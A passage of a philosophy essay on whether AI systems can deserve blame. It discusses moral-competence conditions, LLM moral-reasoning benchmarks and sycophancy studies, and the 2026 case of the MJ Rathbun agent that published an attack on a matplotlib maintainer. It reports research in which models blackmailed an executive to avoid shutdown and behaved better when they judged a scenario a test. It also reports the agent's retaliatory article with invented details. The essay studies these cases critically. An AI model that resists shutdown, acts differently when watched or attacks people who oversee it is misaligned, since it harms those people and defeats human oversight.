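The graded view has the opposite problem, because it may count everything as a fit target of blame to some degree. A thermostat responds to one consideration, the temperature of the room, and a dog responds to many. If every kind of responsiveness counts for something, the thermostat is a fit target to some minute degree. A defender could accept this and say that the rebuke it merits is proportionally small, too small to be worth delivering, but it is hard to believe that a thermostat merits any rebuke at all.

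It would be better to set a zero point, as Coates and Swenson do. Their degrees of responsibility begin only above a minimum, which includes recognising at least some moral reasons. The thermostat recognises none, so it would score 0 in both columns of the tricycle example however well it kept the room at 20°C. The version with the microphone would also score 0.

A minimum is also a threshold, as a critic might object, and it too needs a non-arbitrary place. But less depends on where it is set. Under the simple threshold rule, a small mistake about Jane's abilities could turn an exempt child into someone as fit for blame as an adult. Under the graded view, a child who has only just passed the minimum is a fit target to a very small degree. It may be uncertain whether a dog that drags its injured companion out of traffic has responded to a moral reason. If it has, its score on the graded view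 is slightly above zero, and its owner can go on treating it as before.

However, the zero point has to come from a capacity. If the degree depended on how well correction works, dogs would score quite high, since correction works well on them. So denying premise 4 isn't enough to rescue forward-looking blame. The theorist also has to add a capacity condition to premise 1, and the grading then applies to that capacity.

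Shawn Wang, whose argument Carty discusses, raises a different problem, about the people who blame. Heru is slightly less morally competent than Henry, and both steal from Ann. Heru seems slightly less responsible, but Ann's resentment is too coarse to reflect so small a difference. Wang uses this against theories on which being responsible consists in being an appropriate target of such feelings. Carty answers that emotions can vary finely, citing the many small adjustments parents make as a child grows up. That is plausible over several years, but less so for Ann on the day of the thefts. The problem is less serious for a forward-looking theorist, because blame includes penalties as well as feelings, and Jane's father can take away twenty minutes of computer games instead of thirty.

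### Uneven abilities

A more serious difficulty for the graded view is that it puts several abilities on one scale. In the tricycle example, Jane at nine scored 0.6 and the model 0.5 because the rule counted only reasons that were both recognised and acted on. Averaging the two columns instead reverses their order, with Jane at 0.65 and the model at 0.7. The example gives no grounds for choosing between these rules. Acting may seem more important, since Jimmy minds being pulled off the tricycle, but people often blame someone who knew better more than someone who never saw the problem. Jane didn't recognise the reason in three of her four failures, whereas the model recognised the reason but didn't act on it in four of its five.

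Abilities also differ from one subject to another. Coates and Swenson mention Tara, who notices considerations about wine that most people miss, and Jared, who is generally sensible but misses reasons of etiquette because his family never taught him any. Jane's grasp of morality is uneven too. At four she can understand that kicking hurts, but she may not understand why she should keep quiet about her mother's surprise party. Her father will tell her off for kicking but laugh if she gives away the party. He seems to be judging how fit she is to be blamed for each kind of wrong, which is easier and more useful than working out a single figure for Jane as a whole.

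Behdadi's distinction between making a complaint and answering one also applies to children. Nour, a three-year-old, cries angrily at her father when he promises she can lick the frosting off the beaters and then rinses them out of habit. Behdadi thinks she may be blaming him for breaking his promise, even if it would be wrong to blame her for breaking one of hers.

The model's abilities are uneven in a way that no child's are. Jane learns to stop kicking Jimmy some years before she can explain well why it is wrong, whereas a language model can write that explanation with no experience of playing with other children. Its score of nine out of ten in the table rests on the assumption that anything that can explain a reason has recognised it.

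## A language model given moral problems: moral understanding as the condition

A language model can explain why Jane shouldn't pull Jimmy off his tricycle on the day his rabbit died. It will probably mention that he is already upset, that he may conclude nobody cares, and that Jane can have the tricycle tomorrow. Nine-year-old Jane might give only one of these reasons, but unlike the model, she has lost pets of her own.

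Many philosophers think that only a being with moral understanding can be appropriately blamed, so it matters whether the model understands its own explanation. A forward-looking theorist who agrees can add normative competence as a capacity condition to premise 1 of the overextension objection.

### Two powers and a dictator's son

Wallace, who said that Smart left out the attitudes involved in blame, gave the condition an influential form in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994). He argued that it is fair to hold people to moral demands only if they have the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to control what they do in light of those reasons. People keep these general powers even when they fail to use them. For example, a man who finds a wallet, knows he should return it and spends the money still has both powers.

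In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987), Susan Wolf described a similar condition, the ability to know right from wrong. Her example is JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo grows up at his father's side, admires him and adopts his values. When he comes to power, he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he reflects on his own character, he approves of it. Wolf concluded that JoJo is not responsible for what he does, because his upbringing left him unable to see that it is wrong.

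Wolf excuses JoJo because he can't correct his values, not merely because they came from his father, since everybody's values come from somewhere. Some readers will think JoJo clearly deserves blame, and they may doubt that he is completely unable to correct them. He knows that his victims are terrified and that people abroad call him a monster, and some children of cruel parents do turn against their parents. If JoJo could have come to see what was wrong with torture, he would be responsible under Wolf's own condition. So people can accept the condition and still disagree about whether JoJo meets it.

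The moral understanding condition easily excludes the thermostat with the microphone, which responds only to loudness and pitch. It also excludes the spam filter, because nothing in its word counts represents a supplier who needs to be paid. It probably excludes dogs, which don't seem to know whose food they are taking.

### The psychopath

Psychopaths are the usual human test case for the condition. Psychologists identify them by traits such as callousness, superficial charm and a lack of remorse. The prospect of prison can give a psychopath a reason not to steal a bicycle, although some laboratory studies suggest that psychopaths learn less from punishment than other people do. By Schlick's and Smart's tests, he is responsible to the extent that threats work on him. But if he can't see the owner's loss as any reason not to steal it, the normative competence condition exempts him, and scolding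 him is much like scolding the dog.

The evidence that psychopaths lack moral understanding is mixed. Most children say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting someone would still be wrong. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopaths also distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. He compared ten psychopathic offenders in British secure hospitals with ten other offenders. The psychopaths failed to make the distinction and treated the conventional rules as moral ones, perhaps because they wanted to seem reformed. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) told 109 prisoners in advance how many of the acts on a list were moral violations, so that nobody could look good by condemning everything. Overall psychopathy scores then didn't predict how accurately the prisoners sorted the acts, although some components of the score did.

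Correctly sorting acts into right and wrong doesn't show that someone understands why the wrong ones are wrong. A psychopath may have learned which acts other people call wrong, much as an atheist can learn what counts as blasphemy.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a lack of moral understanding would exempt psychopaths from blame. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, note that several prominent philosophers think psychopaths can be blameworthy in at least one sense, because their actions reflect badly on them.

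### Copying, working it out and caring

Suppose three children all leave Jimmy's tricycle alone on the day his rabbit died. Ada copies her older sister. Ben works out that Jimmy is sad, that losing the tricycle would make him sadder, and that this counts against taking it. Cleo works out the same things and also minds that Jimmy is sad.

If normative competence is only performance, Ada, Ben and Cleo may all have it, as long as Ada always has a sister to copy. If the considerations that make an act right or wrong have to produce the performance, Ada doesn't have it. If competence requires caring about those considerations, Ben doesn't have it either. Wallace's wording fits Ben best, though one might wonder whether anybody could reliably govern his conduct by considerations he didn't care about. A psychopath who passed Aharoni's test might be like Ada or Ben, but he wouldn't be like Cleo.

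Researchers who study language models have drawn the same distinction that separates Ada from Ben. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) attributes it to Haas and colleagues (2026), who distinguish moral performance, producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, the ability to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. The paper adds that tests of performance alone face what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, because a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. UAB, the American university where one of the co-authors works, gives the example of a model that allocates organ transplants. A hospital that cared only about good decisions would still want to know how the model reached them, since a good imitation might fail on a patient unlike any in the tests.

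*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stronger sense of moral competence, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current language models don't have it. The requirement of concern separates Ben from Cleo. But using this sense to decide who is responsible would be circular, because it already includes responsibility.

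### How well models reason about moral problems

Most moral tests of language models measure performance. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, complain that existing evaluations mainly check whether models' judgments match people's. *MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu and colleagues, grades the models' reasoning instead. The researchers worked with 53 experts in moral philosophy to compile 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria for judging an analysis of them. In some dilemmas a person wants advice, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In others an AI system must decide what to do, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

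Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria. Most describe something a good analysis should include, and a few describe mistakes it should avoid. Another language model checks each analysis against the criteria. Suppose a dilemma has 18 points to include and two mistakes to avoid. An analysis that includes nine of the points and makes neither mistake satisfies 11 of the 20 criteria, or 55 per cent. The overall score also gives more weight to the more important criteria.

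The researchers tested 14 models from 2025 on half of the dilemmas and graded the reasoning the models wrote before giving their final answers. GPT-5 satisfied 84.6 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 51.5 per cent of those about weighing considerations logically. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 79.7 and 26.9 per cent. In one dilemma, Gemini's reasoning left out the risk that pupils who rely on an AI chess tutor will stop thinking for themselves and then do worse in tournaments.

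The high scores for harmlessness are weak evidence of understanding, because a blank page would contain no harmful advice either. The low scores elsewhere are also weaker evidence against understanding than they seem. An analysis of about 500 words has to leave something out, and when experts wrote what were meant to be high-quality analyses of 30 of the dilemmas, two groups arguing for opposite conclusions averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1.

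Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written lists of criteria while the models had written essays. So they asked models to write lists too. On 100 of the dilemmas, the lists of three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' lists, whereas the same models' essays had scored 68.2 to 71.9 per cent. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the human criteria broke the benchmark's own rule about generality, and that rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

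Their results show that models know much more about moral problems than the essays suggested. However, four small models did almost as well, with lists covering 81.2 to 86.2 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 8B, whose essays had scored only 53.5 per cent, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a small model matches a leading one on a task, the task may mostly require familiarity with what philosophers usually mention. Zhu and Lazar themselves distinguish having this knowledge from organising it into a reasonable answer.

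Real life also rarely presents moral problems so neatly. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise existing tests for using prepackaged scenarios that already highlight the morally relevant features, and propose also testing whether a model notices that it needs more information. A person eating a friend's unappealing dinner has to notice that the friend's feelings are at stake, but someone who asks about that situation has already worked this out.

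### Whether irrelevant wording changes the verdict

Researchers can get some evidence of whether a model is more like Ada or Ben by changing a detail of a moral problem that shouldn't affect the verdict. If the verdict changes, something besides moral considerations helped produce it. Better essays can't show which of the two the model is more like.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models from 2024 with people. In their first study, 285 Americans and several models considered 22 dilemmas. When a dilemma set the best overall outcome against a moral rule, the models had a stronger preference for inaction than the people did. A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models also tended to answer "no", whereas people didn't. A model with that bias might say "no" when a nurse asks whether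 she should report a colleague's mistake, and "no" again when she asks whether she should keep quiet about it. The researchers found signs that both biases came from fine-tuning the models to be chatbots.

Newer work supports the same conclusion. According to Zhu and Lazar, Shaw and colleagues (2026) found that adding incidental emotional context could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases.

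These findings are evidence that the models' verdicts don't depend on moral considerations alone, but irrelevant factors influence people's verdicts too. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order of the cases influenced even professional philosophers' judgments about moral dilemmas. If any irrelevant influence ruled out normative competence, few adults would be competent. It seems more reasonable to treat instability as evidence of a lower degree of competence, as the graded view allows.

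Even perfect stability would not prove that a model understands. A filter that counts words gives the same verdict whatever order the words come in, because it can't detect their order. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) therefore describes a more informative test, which checks whether a model picks out the same moral features of a case when irrelevant details change. The test also doesn't rely on one language model to judge whether another has answered correctly.

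A model may also have no single moral outlook to test. Another part of *MoReBench* tested how well models reason within particular moral theories. They scored an average of 65.9 per cent as followers of Kant, who based morality on duty, and 64.8 per cent as utilitarians, who aim at the greatest overall happiness. A good philosophy student can also argue for either theory, but her friends could find out which one she believes, whereas it isn't clear that a model believes either.

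### Whether models act on their judgments

Wallace's second power is control, which an essay can't test. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came closer to testing it in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They gave 16 models from Anthropic and other companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical before attempting it.

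The experiment doesn't quite show that these models can recognise a moral reason but can't act on it, partly because the researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being shut down, and partly because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its behaviour. People also do things they admit are wrong, and Wallace would still say they had the power to refrain.

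The researchers found some evidence about that power when they told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. So the model could refrain from blackmail, but it did so much more often when it had described the situation as a test, as a thief may leave a bicycle alone when there is a camera. This is weak evidence that the wrongness of blackmail was not its main reason for refraining.

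### A taxi that doesn't care

Altehenger and colleagues ask whether a machine can be blameworthy for not caring. They compare two taxi drivers. Travis, a human, wants only to maximise his profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Stopping would take time and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi with the same goal. It detects the man, infers that running him over is the most efficient option, and does so. Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to the man's life, and Altehenger and colleagues argue that the same is true of Tesber.

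Altehenger and colleagues rely on a theory by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, who understand caring about something as wanting it for its own sake. On this theory, people are blameworthy for an act if a desire for something bad, or the lack of a desire for something good, explains it. So Altehenger and colleagues have to show that Tesber can have desires and that a missing desire explains what it did.

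The first claim is easy to defend on several theories of desire. If a desire is a disposition to do whatever one represents as bringing about some result, Tesber wants profit. Arpaly and Schroeder prefer a theory based on learning. Suppose Louis is learning to dance with Ella, and whenever she smiles, his brain strengthens whatever connection led to his last step. On their theory, Louis's desire for people to smile at him consists in this strengthening. Tesber wants profit in the same sense if making a profit strengthens whatever process led to it.

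A missing desire is harder to treat as a cause. We can say that the crops failed because the rains didn't come, but it sounds absurd to say that they failed because aliens didn't bring eternal life to everything on Earth, even though that would have saved them. Arpaly and Schroeder explain the difference by saying that the rains might easily have come, whereas the aliens' gift was never a realistic possibility. Altehenger and colleagues apply the same test to Tesber. Its programmers could easily have given it a desire not to kill people, and then it would have stopped. So its lack of that desire explains the killing, and Tesber is blameworthy.

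Altehenger and colleagues use this test to answer the objection that their theory would make dogs and toddlers blameworthy too. Biology prevents a dog or a toddler from having a desire as sophisticated as the desire not to kill people, so the lack of that desire doesn't explain what they do. But the test has the strange result that Tesber is blameworthy partly because it would have been easy to modify. It also seems to exempt psychopaths, whom they are willing to count as blameworthy, if a psychopath's indifference is as deeply rooted in his biology as a toddler's ignorance. They could answer that his brain might easily have developed differently, but that is a claim about the causes of psychopathy, which they don't discuss.

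The blame Altehenger and colleagues have in mind is also mild. It consists of judging that Tesber is ruthless and disapproving of what it did, without resentment or punishment. Delon allowed that people may judge dogs in much the same way. Altehenger and colleagues can blame JoJo this way too, since he is cruel. But Wolf's condition concerns whether he could have known better, and Tesber couldn't have, because it doesn't grasp moral reasons. So Altehenger and colleagues show that one kind of blame might not require normative competence, but not that a machine can have it.

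Their argument applies less easily to a language model than to Tesber. On the dispositional theory, a model that reliably steers conversations towards some result may want that result. But on the learning theory, which Arpaly and Schroeder hold, a desire needs a reward system that is still in place. Developers use rewards to train language models, but the training software administers them, and they stop when training ends. A model with fixed weights therefore seems to have habits left by those rewards but no desires. If so, the lack of a particular desire couldn't explain its bad behaviour, because it would have no desires of any kind.

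### Borrowed judgments

In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) sets two requirements for moral agents. They must respond to moral reasons about as well as people do, and they must be capable of being responsible for their actions, which requires autonomy. Gudmunsen argues that artificial agents can meet the first requirement but normally can't meet both at once.

The main example is an imaginary Moral Decision Machine, which has an enormous database of situations and what a human did in each. To make a decision, it finds a situation that is the same in every relevant respect and does what the human did. Gudmunsen thinks the machine would respond adequately to moral reasons, even without emotions or moral judgement of its own. But it would defer to other people for all its morality.

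Many philosophers find something wrong with moral deference. In an example from Alison Hills, a woman named Eleanor enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a trustworthy friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills thinks Eleanor lacks moral understanding. She might, for example, fail to see that eating chicken is therefore wrong too. Others say that Eleanor's new belief isn't really her own. Gudmunsen thinks only the second complaint applies to the machine, since it would also judge that eating chicken is wrong. If deferring undermines autonomy, the machine isn't responsible for what it does.

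Gudmunsen seems too generous to the machine. The machine gets the chicken case right only because somebody in the database once faced that choice. It is like Ada, but with a database in place of an older sister. Anyone who requires the performance to be produced in the right way will say that the machine doesn't understand why eating chicken is wrong. The example is most useful to those who think that performance is enough, because it shows what they would have to accept.

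Gudmunsen suggests that language models might also defer, since they work from what people have written, but calls them a borderline case. They are certainly less dependent than the Moral Decision Machine, because they answer problems that nobody has posed before. In another part of Zhu and Lazar's study, considerations found only in the models' lists outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' lists by more than two to one. The models may still have taken these additional considerations from other texts. But Jane also learned most of what she knows about right and wrong from other people, and by nine she can apply it to new cases and sometimes use it against her father. If a model can do the same, it is hard to say why its judgments are more borrowed than hers.

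Gudmunsen also argues that an agent isn't autonomous in doing something if the causal source of its action is something another agent did. The causal source is roughly the earlier cause on which the action most closely depends. This rules out autonomy for most designed machines, because their behaviour depends so closely on their designers' choices. But Gudmunsen thinks artificial agents could be autonomous if they evolved without anyone choosing their values.

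Engineers could easily have given Tesber better desires. Altehenger and colleagues think this helps to make it blameworthy, whereas Gudmunsen thinks the engineers' control over its desires tends to excuse it. Altehenger and colleagues answer a related objection by saying that a ruthless man is ruthless even if evil neuroscientists made him so. That is convincing if blaming him only describes what he is like, but less so if it also means holding that he should have done better, because then it matters whether he ever had a chance to.

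### Whether consciousness is required

The Moral Decision Machine illustrates that performance doesn't require consciousness. Producing that performance in the right way doesn't obviously require consciousness either. Ben has to be sensitive to Jimmy's sadness and see that it counts against taking the tricycle, but that description includes no requirement that he feel anything.

David Shoemaker understands caring as a disposition to have certain emotions. Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms have no desires because they can't feel pleasure or pain, and so can't show good or ill will. Altehenger and colleagues reject her view because most of the theories of desire they consider don't mention feelings. So the disagreement over consciousness is mostly about what caring is, not about a separate condition. Consciousness isn't enough for caring, since a psychopath feels pleasure and pain but may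 still not care.

Gudmunsen argues that consciousness can't be necessary for moral agency, because people are good at telling which beings are moral agents although they don't know which non-human beings are conscious. This argument isn't decisive, because people could pick out gold long before anyone knew about atoms, even though something has to be made of the right atoms to be gold. Perhaps people identify moral agents by signs that have so far always gone with consciousness, such as being able to talk about right and wrong. Language models can do that too, so the signs may no longer be reliable.

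If caring requires feelings, a machine that cared could presumably also suffer from people's anger. Altehenger and Menges could then no longer defend blaming it by arguing that blame does it no harm.

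## An AI agent that attacked a critic and then apologised: taking part in the exchange of reasons

If Jane's father tells her that hitting people is wrong, she can hold him to it the next time he threatens to hit the neighbour. Some philosophers care more about whether speakers can be held to what they say than about what they feel. These philosophers treat blame as a challenge made within the practice of giving and asking for reasons, and they reject premise 2 of the overextension objection, that to correct a being for something it did is to blame it. On their view, a fit target of blame must be able to answer a challenge, and others must be able to hold it to the answer.

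Language models routinely answer challenges. In February 2026, an AI agent responded to a volunteer programmer by publicly attacking him, and apologised soon afterwards.

### The rejected code

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by running programs and posting online. The agent in this case, MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, which lets agents work on their own for long stretches. It submitted a change to matplotlib, a free library for drawing graphs. According to Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), people download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. Its volunteer maintainers had received so much poor work from coding agents that they had begun to require that any new code come with a human who could show they understood it.

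The agent claimed that its change would make an operation 36 per cent faster. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected the change. He noted that the agent's own website identified it as an AI and that "this issue is intended for human contributors" (DeepakNess, *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*). About half an hour later, the agent replied with a link to an article on its blog about his "gatekeeping behavior". It also told him to "judge the code, not the coder" (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

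The article was about 1,100 words long. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* quotes its opening, which said that Shambaugh had closed the request "not because it was wrong" but because he had decided that AI agents weren't welcome. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) dates the episode to 11 February and adds that the agent had researched Shambaugh and accused him of bias.

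Shambaugh gave his side in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. In the second post, which the AI Incident Database reprints, he explained that he had set the task aside for beginners, who could learn from it and be proud of the result. Writing up the task had taken him longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected the code no matter who had sent it.

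Other people criticised the agent too, and it published an apology. It wrote that it had crossed a line, and that in future it would read a project's policies before contributing and keep its replies to the work rather than the people. But it left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

### The person who ran the agent

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later, calling the project a "social experiment". According to the operator's statement, which the AI Incident Database reprints, the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported that somebody had commented, the operator usually wrote something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent passed on the negative reactions, the operator told it only, "you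 should act more professional".

The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It contained no instruction to harm anyone, but it described the agent as a "scientific programming God" that should not stand down when it was right. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down was added.

Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh put the chance that the agent attacked him without direction at 75 per cent, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20 per cent, and that a human was posing as an AI at 5 per cent. His best evidence is that the code, the attack and the apology all came during 59 hours of activity at regular intervals, day and night. This is good evidence that a machine did the writing, but weaker evidence that nobody told it what to write, since the operator could have sent it a message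 at any point in those hours.

### Parrots and scorekeepers

The American philosopher Robert Brandom gives the most detailed account of what it takes to join in the exchange of reasons, in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He imagines a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but it has not claimed that anything is red, because it doesn't know that red things are coloured, or that something red all over can't also be green. A thermostat likewise responds reliably to cold without applying the concept of cold. Champagne's *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility* borrows a similar example, a chunk of iron that reliably rusts in the wet without conceiving of the world as wet.

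Brandom explains what the parrot lacks in terms of two statuses, commitment and entitlement. A speaker takes on a commitment by making a claim. If Tom tells his sister that the bathroom is free, he is committed to everything that follows from this, including that their mother isn't in it, whether or not he has thought about her. He is also responsible for backing the claim up if somebody questions it. An entitlement is the right to make the claim. Tom has it if he has just looked, or if someone reliable told him. People usually grant one another entitlement until there is a reason not to, since otherwise no conversation would get far.

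Participants keep score by tracking what they and others are committed and entitled to. If Tom's sister heard their mother lock the door, she will count him as committed to the claim that the bathroom is free, but not as entitled to it. Two claims are incompatible if being committed to one rules out being entitled to the other. When Tom hears a splash, he should take his claim back. If he keeps insisting that the bathroom is free, his sister will stop relying on what he says about it.

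Unlike the parrot, a language model can list what follows from something's being red, though it may never have seen anything red. Arai and Tsugawa, in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, suggest that Brandom's theory of meaning, which explains words by their role in reasoning, fits these models rather well. But a speaker can know what a claim would commit someone to without being committed to it, as an actor does when he delivers a murderer's confession on stage.

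### The score in the matplotlib quarrel

We can score the quarrel as if both sides were participants.

| Move | Commitment | Entitlement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent submits its code | The change is an improvement worth having | The gain in speed, until the maintainers judge it too fragile |
| Shambaugh declines it | The task is for humans, and the sender isn't one | The project's policy and the agent's own website |
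| The agent attacks him | He rejected good code out of bias | Weak, because he had given another reason and the agent never asked about it |
| Shambaugh explains | Beginners need this task more than matplotlib needs the speed | He wrote the task up for beginners |
| The agent apologises | The attack was unfair, and the agent will act differently | For the promise, it depends on whether the agent can keep it |

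The agent's attack was partly justified. Shambaugh did close the request because an AI had sent it, and his brief comment didn't mention any fault in the code. It would have been reasonable to ask why that mattered if the code was good. Instead, the agent inferred that he was prejudiced and, by his account, supported the accusation with invented details. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its article and had read only its side of the dispute.

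Each move replies to the one before it and gives a reason, which no dog or thermostat has done. If taking part in the exchange only meant producing suitable moves, the agent took part, although it behaved badly. But we could also fill in the commitment column for lines in a play. To find out whether the agent's apology was more than such a line, we have to look at what happened, or could have happened, after it.

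### Keeping a promise from one session to the next

Jane's apology to Jimmy isn't worth much if she has forgotten it by the next time they play. The models behind MJ Rathbun kept nothing from one session to the next. The agent's personality file included the line "Each session, you wake up fresh." According to the same file, the agent's files were its memory.

Forgetting between sessions need not have stopped the agent from keeping its promise. If it wrote the promise into one of its files, later sessions would begin by reading it. People with bad memories do something similar with diaries, and companies keep promises made by employees who have since left. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single model could have kept the promise. If anything could, it was the agent as a whole, made up of the account, the files and whichever model was reading them at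 the time.

However, the agent could also delete whatever it had written in the file. People can forget a promise or decide to ignore it, but that doesn't release them, because others also keep track of their commitments. Shambaugh can go on counting MJ Rathbun as committed, whatever the file contains. But he would have no reason to expect the agent to act on its promise, and there is no sign that the agent ever saved it.

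Ordinary chatbots raise a further difficulty because many copies of a model can run at once. Suppose one copy admits to a user that it gave the wrong dose for a medicine, and a minute later another copy gives the same wrong dose to somebody else. If the commitment belongs to the model, meaning the weights that all the copies share, the model has just broken it, and probably does so thousands of times a day. If the commitment belongs to the conversation, it lapses when the user closes the window. Either way, a scorekeeper has little to do. An agent with a name, an account and its own files is a better candidate for holding commitments than the model or the conversation, so the matplotlib case is about as favourable to machines as any from early 2026.

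### Two posts that contradict each other

An apology also has to fit with the speaker's other claims. The agent's apology contradicted its attack, yet both stayed on its website. A person who apologised for an article would normally take it down or add a note. Shambaugh treats the failure to do either as a sign that no human was watching. The failure also suggests that the apology didn't affect anything else the agent was doing.

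The agent later commented on the claim that its operator was responsible for what it had done. It wrote that a human subordinate "can be corrected, retrained, or terminated", whereas an operator can do little to an agent except add a note to its instructions. It added, "I can only operate within the parameters I was given."

This is a poor argument, because switching off an agent is much easier than dismissing an employee. It also undermines the apology, because if the agent could only do what its parameters allowed and nobody could correct it, it is unclear what its promise to do better meant. In the same comment, the agent described guidance from its operator but also implied that it had deployed itself. The Shamblog calls the comment confused and advises against giving it much weight.

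People contradict themselves constantly, so inconsistency alone doesn't disqualify anyone from the exchange of reasons. But a person who hears that two of his claims conflict will usually give one up, explain the conflict away or at least look uncomfortable. A language model can do the first two within a conversation, often very well. In this case, nothing connected the agent's apology to the rest of what it had published.

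### Apologising for everything

An apology answers an accusation only if the speaker might have rejected the accusation. Some people, for example, say sorry when a stranger bumps into them, which is polite, but nobody takes it as an admission.

Suppose an agent receives 100 justified complaints and 100 unjustified ones, and apologises in response to 95 of the justified complaints and 80 of the unjustified ones. Of its 175 apologies, 95 are for something it really did wrong, which is 54 per cent. Since 50 per cent of all the complaints were justified, an apology is almost no evidence that the complaint was justified. If the agent had apologised in response to only ten of the unjustified complaints, the figure would be 95 out of 105, or 90 per cent.

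Those numbers are invented, but researchers have measured how readily models give way to unfounded criticism. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked three leading models of the time questions in mathematics and medicine, then disputed their answers. The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7 per cent of cases, and from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5 per cent. Challenges that cited a source were the most likely to make models abandon right answers.

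The researchers counted both kinds of change as sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. That seems harsh on the larger group, since a participant should drop a wrong answer when challenged. Giving some weight to a citation can also be reasonable. The 14.7 per cent is more troubling, because in those cases the model gave up claims it was entitled to make. Even so, the figure shows a tendency to give way, not a total inability to stand firm, and all three models were at least a generation older than those in use by the end of 2026.

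Models can also be too stubborn. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues found that models tended to keep an answer when they could see that they had given it, but also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. MJ Rathbun's instructions not to stand down pushed it towards stubbornness. It treated a routine rejection as an injustice, then backed down completely.

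The agent's critics were right, so apologising was the correct response. But it isn't clear that their reasons produced the apology. Children sometimes say sorry only because a parent makes them, and the other child generally knows that such an apology means little. By the operator's account, the agent reported the criticism and was told to act more professionally. It may have apologised because the critics had a point, because of what the operator said, or because models tend to give way when enough people object. To tell these explanations apart, somebody would have had to accuse the agent, just as angrily, of something it hadn't done and see whether it still apologised.

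### Having something to lose

The quarrel also led to an apology from a human. The technology magazine Ars Technica covered the story and attributed to Shambaugh several quotations that an AI tool had made up. The magazine retracted the article, and the reporter apologised and accepted responsibility. Readers left more than 1,300 comments. Shambaugh thought that, on the whole, the system had worked, because everyone knew whom to be unhappy with and the magazine had to earn back its readers' trust.

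He thought the agent was different because it was "ephemeral, editable, and can be endlessly duplicated". Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn make a related point about machines in general in *AI Assertion*, where they argue that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and those it deals with can sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. A model that developers have also fine-tuned to give correct answers may meet it, but they think it still fails the second.

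One could reply that people did sanction MJ Rathbun. They stopped trusting anything under that name, Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account on GitHub, the site where it submitted its code, went quiet. Losing maintainers' trust was a setback for an agent whose whole task was to get them to accept its code. A sanction may not have to hurt, either. When Tom's sister stops believing him about the bathroom, he loses standing as an informant even if he never notices.

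This reply is right about pain, but the sanction still has to follow whoever earned it. The operator could have restarted the same agent under a new name that afternoon, with the same files and none of the bad reputation. A human troll can open a new account too, but he keeps his memories and may worry that someone will connect him with the old account. So the obstacle is partly practical. If agents had identities that their operators couldn't discard, people could at least hold a grudge against one. Champagne doubts this would be enough, because he thinks only a being with "skin in the game", something vital to gain or lose, can really be responsible.

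### Participants, courtesy and tools

Brandom's theory gives the best support to the view that language models already take part in the exchange of reasons. On his account, being committed to a claim is a social status, like being married, so a brain scan couldn't detect it. People treated MJ Rathbun as having made claims, they disputed those claims, and it replied. If the status consists in people treating one another in this way, that can seem enough to make MJ Rathbun a participant.

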